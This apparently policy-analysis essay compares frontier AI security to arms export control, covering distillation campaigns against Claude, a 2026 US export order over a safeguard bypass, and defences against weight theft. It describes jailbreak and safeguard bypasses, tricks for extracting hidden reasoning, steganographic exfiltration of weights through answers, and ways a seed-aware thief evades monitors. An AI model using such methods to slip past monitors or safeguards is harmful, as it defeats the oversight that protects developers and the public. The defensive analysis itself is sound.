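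An AI company can monitor how customers use its product far more closely than an embassy official can monitor an exported missile. It can examine a request within seconds and cut off the customer the same day. But the official knows which government bought the missile and can hold it to its promises. When an AI company closes a fraudulent account, it often fails to punish the person behind it, who can open another.

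The United States also sells weaker versions of some weapons abroad. Several foreign buyers of the Abrams tank received it without the depleted-uranium armor on the American version. The United States has never exported the F-22 fighter. AI companies do something similar when they sell the public a model with extra safeguards, reserve a less restricted one for vetted users, and keep their newest models to themselves.

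The parallel is weaker than it looks, though, because a model with safeguards usually still has the ability they block, and users keep looking for prompts that get around them. The crew of a tank sold without the special armor has no similar way to get it. On the other hand, the company can patch a hosted model for every customer at once, while an exported tank has to go to a workshop to be changed.

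The safeguards on Fable had some effect. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that calls itself Z.ai abroad, tried to copy the model's hacking skills and eventually gave up, according to Anthropic. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A reduced export version protects little if buyers can get a comparable product without the reductions.

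### What a customer can take without stealing anything

Some of the answers that customers get from a model are dangerous in themselves. Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defenses, aimed at Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Alibaba used Claude to help design its own AI models and the environments it trains them in. But security staff at AI companies worry most about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's ability.

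In the simplest form, a developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, *x*, and stores its answers, *y*. It then adjusts the weights of its own model to make those answers more probable. If that model assigns probability *q*(*y* | *x*) to an answer, training minimizes the average of

−log *q*(*y* | *x*)

over all the stored pairs. The result is useful because the trained model also tends to give better answers to prompts that weren't in the collection. The strong model can help in other ways too, by grading the weaker model's answers or by inventing problems for it to practice on.

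A model usually learns more from the reasoning behind an answer than from the answer itself. A page of worked algebra, for example, shows it a method that it could hardly learn from "x = 7" alone. For this reason, Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and people trying to copy Claude spend much of their effort on tricking it into revealing the full version.

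Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Disputes start when a competitor distills their models without permission. OpenAI has complained publicly about this since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures for three Chinese developers that had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in September it reported on seven. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

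| Developer | Disclosed in | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not given | over 150,000 | not given separately |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | not given | over 13 million | not given separately |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
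| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was about half of Alibaba's average. The September report gives no totals for SenseTime, which bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax's reseller. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's operators made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That count overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two would count some exchanges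 twice.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. It matched internet addresses and payment methods, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. Data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is good evidence, but Anthropic is the investigator and the injured party, and it has lobbied for tighter controls on China.

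The US agencies' advisory names five of the same developers and adds a sixth, StepFun. It says the campaigns also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Oddly, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the second half of 2025, among the sources for DeepSeek's R1, which came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1, but their list is still weak evidence about which models were used to train which.

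How much ability the copiers gained is much less certain than how many requests they sent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole owes to distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the evidence they cite, the scale of the campaigns, shows effort more than results. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about them, since better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Its September report gives no figures for either finding.

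Outside testing gives a rough idea of what the copiers still lacked. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers measured K3's hacking ability in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten.

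This gap probably overstates how much ability distillation fails to transfer. Fable's safeguards block much of its hacking ability, so its answers were a poor source for the skills that the testers measured. The testers also ran the American models with safeguards switched off. And Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot presented K3, which left little time to collect and use the data. The gap may be smaller in ordinary programming. To judge how much distillation transferred, one would need to know how well K3 would have done without any American data, which nobody outside Moonshot knows.

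### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

If a model's abilities leak out through its answers, guarding the weights might seem pointless, because a foreign state could become a customer. This objection has some force against the most dramatic comparisons with weapons, since a submarine can't be reconstructed through questions and answers.

But the objection works only if the leak is nearly complete. In the previous section's example, a $300 million measure cut five percentage points off the chance of a theft that would do $24 billion of harm. Suppose distillation has already caused a fraction *f* of that harm, so that theft would add only the rest. The benefit of the measure is then

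0.05 × (1 − *f*) × $24 billion,

which is more than $300 million as long as *f* is below 75 percent. The numbers are still invented, but they show how far the leak must go before protection stops being worth the money. K3's results suggest that it hasn't gone that far for hacking, at least.

Stealing a model's weights is also much faster than distilling the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under 40 minutes. Alibaba's operators needed months and more than 151 million exchanges, and Alibaba still had to train its own model on the results. Someone who steals weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, including skills that no distiller thought to ask about.

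Thieves can also steal models that are not for sale. Customers can't distill a model that a company keeps for its own research, and a foreign state may want that model most. If an unreleased model can do AI research by itself, the case that worried Aschenbrenner, guarding its weights protects nearly all of its value.

A thief also escapes the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the company's servers, so they would not come with the stolen file. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, but a thief can usually remove it with modest further training. Distilled models also lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic points out. But a distiller has to learn from a model whose safeguards are working, as Zhipu found with Fable, whereas a thief can use any capabilities the safeguards were blocking.

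An AI company also couldn't monitor how thieves used a stolen copy of its model. Anthropic found that a hacking group, which it links to Russian intelligence, was using Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The group had targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic could discover and disrupt this because the group was using Anthropic's own service. If the group had been running a stolen copy on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no logs to read or account to close. A thief could also study the stolen weights to find weaknesses, then exploit them in the version the company still sells.

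Unlike a thief, who has only the version they stole, a customer can switch to each new model when it is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A state that wanted to keep up with American AI would have good reason to both steal models and use them as a customer.

Defense practices such as vaults, clearances and need-to-know rules for employees can make the weights harder to steal, but they don't apply to distillers, who get access as customers. Uren doubts that anything short of an outright ban would stop distillers, and a ban would keep everyone else out too. A company could sell its best model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos. Distillers would then have far fewer accounts to hide among, but the company would lose most of its customers for the model.

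## The June 2026 export-control order as a test

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals everywhere from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defense contractors have worked under similar rules for decades, but nobody had applied such a rule to an AI model sold to the public. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

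### The order

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organizations. According to a person close to the company quoted by Freifeld for Reuters, the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department can send such a letter privately, without public consultation, and it takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment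 to particular customers in China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they did not review this letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that their review was not required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. On this wording, Anthropic could not serve anyone in Toronto without a license, even an American. Under the deemed-export part of the order, it also could not serve a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, though it could serve her colleague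 with a green card. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department had never used it before, according to an export-control expert cited in a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. The second lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason, but his order applied equally to Britain and China.

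More fundamentally, using a model may not count as receiving an export. The deemed-export rule applies when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. If a contractor shows a foreign engineer the drawings of a sonar array, she learns something about how to build one. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code.

The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since customers can use a model's answers to copy some of its ability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing model access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run. The rule doesn't treat sharing object code as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.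 Distillation is also laborious and incomplete, so it would be odd to treat model access more strictly because of it.

Three Commerce Department advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 support the same conclusion. In them, the department took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked this power.

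In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) still found the legal framework plausible on its face. He wrote that the weights fit the export rules best, but that controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The government might instead treat some of the model's answers, such as instructions that help someone build hacking tools, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would also have to show that it couldn't rely on Anthropic's safeguards to block those answers.

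### The dispute over the safeguards

The two sides disagreed about this. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to making a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

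Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code.

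If those tests are right, the Amazon finding was a weak reason to withdraw the model. But the government had some reason to worry about what testers would find next. Anthropic stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. On the day Fable came out, a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" toward one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team got harmful answers to single questions in a few hours. After two more days, its method sometimes worked for attacks with several steps.

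### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list had more than 100 American organizations, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the original order had barred from models their company had built. Lutnick could change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted.

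Within two weeks, the government had stopped sorting individual Mythos users by nationality. It chose organizations instead and let all their staff use the model, whatever their citizenship. This is closer to a facility clearance than to the deemed-export rule, although the rules for classified work would have excluded nearly all the foreign employees. Anthropic had already been choosing which organizations could use Mythos, but now the government had to approve them.

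The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. None of the reported terms required Anthropic to determine its users' nationalities.

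### Who lost access

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models kept working, so most customers could switch to them. Switching could require a business to find all the software that called Fable, including internal tools, automated agents and programs that always choose the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check for indirect connections through their suppliers as well. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and said losing access had significantly affected its business. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

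The European Union had gained access to Mythos only earlier that month, after weeks of talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Ban Sparks Global Concern*. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut them off a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be making a mistake if they didn't diversify. The legal scholar Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since the stated concern was a bypass that anyone could use. But an ally that relies on an American model to find flaws in its power grid would still lose that help if it were cut off, whatever the motive.

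Even perfect identity checks would not have helped allies in Europe and Canada, because the order barred every foreign person. Anthropic's inability to identify which users were foreign persons instead affected the Americans and permanent residents in the United States whom the order allowed it to serve.

Arms exporters avoid this kind of surprise because the government approves each foreign buyer before delivery. American officials raised concerns about a Mythos partner with suspected links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, after Anthropic had already given it access.

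### Would it have worked with more notice?

The episode may show that nationality rules cannot work for a mass service. If so, a company would fail to apply them even with months to prepare, and a government that wanted to restrict a model would end up using some other criterion. Alternatively, Anthropic may have failed because it had no notice and no system for checking nationality. In that case, a prepared company should be able to cut off foreign users within hours and keep serving Americans.

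Preparation would clearly help with users abroad. AI companies already refuse service to whole countries, though determined users get around the blocks. It is harder to identify the well over ten million people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A Seattle internet address doesn't show whether a user is one of them. An ordinary driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, and roughly half of Americans have no valid passport.

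Defense contractors handle this with technology control plans, which specify who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends such plans for AI companies' own staff. They work well for employees because the firm has hired and screened them all. An AI company could pass a similar duty on to its business customers, as the Pentagon does with subcontractors. An American bank already records whether each new employee is a citizen or a permanent resident, because immigration law requires it. With a few months' notice, the bank could probably limit a model to the employees allowed to use it. A retailer with a chatbot on its website could not limit access this way, because it knows no more about its shoppers' nationality than Anthropic does.

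At this scale, even a good check would wrongly pass many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million foreign users try to keep their access and the check wrongly passes one in a thousand. Then 50,000 people would be using the model without a license. A contractor checking 500 foreign employees with the same error rate would wrongly pass 0.5 people on average. Export law allows civil penalties even when a company did not know it was breaking the rules, so an AI company would have reason to cut off everyone's access again unless the government agreed in advance that a reasonable effort was enough.

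No frontier AI company seems to have tried to check the nationality of all its users. HSF Kramer presumes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in response to the order so that it could collect citizenship data. But PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the new policy to June 8, four days before the order, and reports that the changes apply only to consumer accounts. The identity checks apply only to a "small subset" of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, so they couldn't limit the service to Americans.

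Later releases give each reading some support. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it hoped to widen access within weeks. Because OpenAI set the limit before the launch, it did not have to take the model away from anyone, which supports the view that preparation matters. But choosing a few organizations is much easier than sorting a mass market by citizenship. Anthropic now sells a successor to Fable 5 to individual subscribers and through three cloud companies, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The government has therefore restricted models to short lists of organizations temporarily, then let companies sell them widely, which is roughly what the first reading predicts.

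But the government may never have wanted an Americans-only service. An official said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If officials wanted the model off the market for everyone, a ban on foreign users was an available legal tool, and it worked because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. In that case, the episode is weak evidence about whether nationality rules could work for a company that had prepared for them.

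Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for checking security claims and choosing a proportionate remedy. The settlement fits his view, since its technical part was an improved classifier. With such a process, the government might have asked for the classifier first, or for a temporary block on a wider range of hacking requests, while Fable stayed on sale for everything else.

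The government could still issue another nationality order. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the government's voluntary arrangement for seeing models before release. A company could keep serving Americans under such an order only if it had already collected proof of nationality from all its customers. Many of those customers could switch to a competitor that didn't ask for proof.

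## Running the same model in many places

The June order dealt with foreigners who use a model without receiving its weights. AI companies also send the weights abroad, to data centers near their customers. A submarine builder can keep its most sensitive drawings in a few approved rooms, and defense storage rules are written for that arrangement. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users has to keep its models on running computers at many sites, often in buildings it doesn't own.

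### From storage to answer

When a lawyer in Mumbai asks Claude to check a contract, her request travels to a data center, where software passes it to a group of chips that already hold a copy of the model. The data center normally stores the weights as encrypted files. When a group of chips goes into service, its servers decrypt the files and load the weights into the chips' memory, where they stay until the group shuts down or switches to another model.

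The chips generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, they read the weights from memory again, use them to score every possible next token, and choose one partly at random, favoring high scores. A company therefore can't lock the weights away between requests. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. But the selection changes from token to token, so the whole model has to be available.

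NVIDIA demonstrated Qwen3.8 on a cabinet-sized system with 72 chips, but smaller setups are possible. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits Moonshot's Kimi K3 onto one server with eight chips by storing most of its parameters at about 2.5 bits each.

One group of chips can serve only so many people at once, so a popular model needs many groups, each with its own copy. Companies spread these groups across several sites because chips are scarce and they take them where they can get them, and because a power failure at a single site could stop the whole service. Some customers must also keep certain data in their own country or even their own building (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026).

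### Clouds and countries

On September 29, 2026, Amazon began running Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Seoul, and Sonnet 5 in Singapore, according to *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur* (Blanco, 2026). India followed in October with the same two models and the smaller Haiku 4.5, according to *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* (Free Press Journal). In November, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced that Microsoft would bring the Claude models in Copilot under its commitment to process European customers' data in Europe. These announcements are about where the companies process requests, but a computer needs a model's weights to process a request, so the weights must be in those places too.

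Who manages the service also varies. Google Cloud customers can choose whether Google or Anthropic manages the version of Claude they use (Gerstenhaber, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, 2026). Amazon runs a separate cloud region for the US government, where verified public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

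On December 2, Amazon offered to run Claude inside customers' own data centers. The customer provides space and power, and Amazon installs and operates the machines. Interested organizations include Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company.

OpenAI's and Google's models also run in many places. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in European and Asian data centers for years, and in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced new sites in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom. Google runs Gemini in its own data centers around the world. In 2025 it also began offering Gemini on machines in customers' buildings, including machines with no internet connection.

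All this puts the weights within reach of people who don't work for the developer. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Claude's weights can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them. He inferred from the regions where Claude was on sale that Amazon, Google and Microsoft held copies in many ordinary data centers. He thought a competent espionage team at one of these companies could extract the weights if a senior executive gave the order, and he estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

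Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud. Anthropic also said its policy did not commit it to stopping the attack Habryka described, because the policy excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that a definition of "insider" broad enough to include cloud staff would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Anthropic disputed that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights, though authorized access is a narrower category than access to the machines.

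A theft ordered by an Amazon executive seems unlikely, since Amazon invests in Anthropic and would put its whole cloud business at risk. A foreign intelligence service recruiting a technician is a more realistic worry. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security the company adopted for Claude Opus 4, left out of scope both insiders working for a state and state hackers who specifically target the company. It did require hosting partners to have equivalent controls, such as access approvals, audit logs and penetration tests. A prime defense contractor passes its security duties to subcontractors in much the same way, but government inspectors can check the subcontractors.

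### US rules on weights abroad

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a license to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It made exceptions for many transfers involving companies from the United States and 18 close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

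No general rule seems to have replaced it. A company can therefore usually send weights to Seoul or Mumbai without government permission, though older restrictions still cover embargoed countries and some military users. A submarine builder would need permission to send even unclassified technical drawings to either city.

The June 2026 order showed how quickly companies can lose this freedom. On a plain reading, its worldwide license requirement covered both sending a copy of the weights to a foreign data center and answering a foreigner's questions. Under such an order, a company that depends on foreign data centers would have to find other chips for the customers it could still serve.

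### Why approved rooms don't carry over

ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, covers wall construction, alarms, soundproofing, access control, and shielding against stray electronic signals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with help from security staff at AI companies, adapts these rules for data centers that hold the most sensitive models. It would also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms.

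Secure rooms suit a weapons design because the few people who need the drawings can come to the room. A chatbot's customers can't do that, but an AI company could build secure rooms around its servers instead. It would need them at every site, and millions of requests and answers would still have to pass in and out.

An inference server is more like a weapon in service than a weapon's drawings, because both the server and the weapon have to work where their owner can't fully control the surroundings. An F-35 carries secret software and materials to air bases abroad, and the Pentagon has programs to protect such technology from tampering if an enemy captures it. Protection can fail in a crisis. In 2001, a US Navy spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and its crew managed to destroy only part of the secret equipment and documents on board.

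### Sealing the chip

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but chips have to decrypt them to compute with them. **Confidential computing** is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The hardware sets aside part of the machine's memory that even the computer's administrator can't read.

The owner of the weights must first use **attestation** to check that a distant machine has this protection. The chip's maker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the chip signs the fingerprint with its key. The owner sends the decryption key for the weights only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software. If a technician has added code that copies the weights to another disk, the fingerprint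 will not match and the owner will not send the decryption key.

Parts of this are in commercial use. NVIDIA sells AI chips with confidential computing, and Amazon builds its servers around a system called Nitro, which gives Amazon's own staff no administrator login. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The new version, Nitro v7, extends the protection to AI chips. Amazon says Nitro v7 is one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to let Claude run in customers' buildings, according to the Ukrainian news item *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026).

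Amazon mainly advertises Nitro v7 as a way to keep customers' data from Amazon and Anthropic. When Claude runs on a bank's premises, Anthropic also needs to keep the model's weights from the bank and from anyone who bribes the bank's guards. Isolation can help protect both the data and the weights, but protecting the weights is harder because the attacker may be alone with the hardware.

The products fall short here. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory and its main board, and used it to extract attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors.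 Someone with such a key could make a tampered machine look genuine and trick the model's owner into sending it the weights.

Current systems also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to carry data out. The SL5 draft describes two possible solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that has the AI chip protect itself without trusting the ordinary processor, and that checks the order of the chip's tasks. This would need chipmakers' cooperation, and new hardware features take years. A company could also restrict its chips to a small set of operations that it has verified can't leak data, alone or together, but this would make the software harder to write.

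Confidential computing can therefore already make theft much harder for a cloud administrator who has only software access, but a state that can get unsupervised physical access to a server is still a serious threat.

### Limiting what leaves

Model weights are much larger than most answers, so a company can slow down a thief, however he got in, by capping how much data can leave the place where it keeps the weights. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" caps, and that it expected eventually to set them so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. To set the caps, Anthropic also had to work out where its data was going. The SL5 draft proposes enforcing the cap in hardware, so that a hacker who controls the software couldn't raise it.

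The protection depends on how much text the site sends out. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 1.4 terabytes. A token of English text is about 4 bytes. If a site produces *n* tokens a day and the company sets the cap at exactly that rate, a full copy takes

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 4*n* days.

| Tokens a day | Daily cap | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 40 gigabytes | 35 days |
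| 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | about 8 hours |

A thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and people would notice. If he used 5 percent of it, the theft would take almost two years at the smaller site but a week at the larger one. A real cap must also be high enough for busy hours, which leaves unused allowance that a thief could take at quiet times.

A trillion tokens a day is a realistic figure for a mass service. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or over 40 trillion a day. That total includes the text users send in and covers many models and sites, so no single site would come near it. Spreading the traffic over more sites doesn't solve the problem. If ten sites each have a tenth of the traffic and a tenth of the cap, a thief who breaks into all of them can take a different tenth of the weights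 from each and finish as quickly as at one big site.

Compression can help either side. At 2.5 bits per parameter, as in QuantTrio's version of K3, the same model would shrink to roughly 0.9 terabytes, and the 35 days would fall to about 22. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much time thieves can save by compressing a model. It recommends limiting data transfers within the data center as well as out of it.

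Ordinary text compresses much better than weights, though, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), so a defender could compress the answers and lower the cap. If answers shrank to a tenth of their size, a copy from the trillion-token site would take three and a half days instead of 8 hours. For the most capable models, the paper proposes a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full answer for the customer and sends short questions to the stronger one, which replies in only a few bits.

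These limits work far better for a model that a company uses internally, at low volume, than for one it sells to the public. A few thousand researchers can get by with modest output and can leave much of the data inside the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues write that their approach "assumes covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where that assumption is false, the draft calls for other controls. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research on an air-gapped network, with no public customers.

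### Checking what the traffic contains

The example may be too pessimistic, because a cap limits only the amount of outgoing data. If a company also checks that the data really are answers, the thief can't use the whole allowance. Simple filters would catch a server that sent raw weights, since long strings of numbers look nothing like a conversation. A careful thief would instead hide the weights in normal-looking answers. The altered server might write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer would decode the text.

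Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed catching this by rerunning requests on a second, trusted server. The method works because the randomness in a model's answers comes from a starting number, called a seed, that both servers can use. In one common method, the server gives each possible token *i* a score *l*ᵢ, adds a random number *g*ᵢ fixed by the seed, and picks the token with the largest

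*l*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ,

where *T* controls how much the scores matter relative to the randomness. An honest server should therefore pick the same token as the trusted one. Checking is also cheaper than writing the answer, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process all its tokens at once.

But servers that haven't been tampered with sometimes produce different tokens too. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues measured these harmless differences and looked for tokens that the differences couldn't explain. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a site that sends out about 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead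 of one.

A patient thief might still deviate so rarely that no single token looked suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed this in October by adding up evidence over many answers. Their monitor starts with a tally of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the tally. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the tally by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The full method averages seven such tallies, each with a different threshold for suspicion, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. On an honest server, the tally isn't expected to grow, and a theorem from 1939 shows that the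 chance it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in *q*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

The researchers tested the monitor on four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion active or total parameters. It detected a thief who didn't know the seed in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. A simple alarm based on the 2025 method never detected this attack and went off in every honest trial.

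A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because he can limit his changes to tokens that were nearly tied. On one model, the monitor missed such a thief in every trial of 250 answers, even when he sent 0.03 bits per token. At a trillion tokens a day, that rate would leak 3.8 gigabytes daily, enough to copy the 1.4-terabyte model in about a year. At 10 billion tokens a day, copying it would take a century. A monitor that checked more than 250 answers might catch him.

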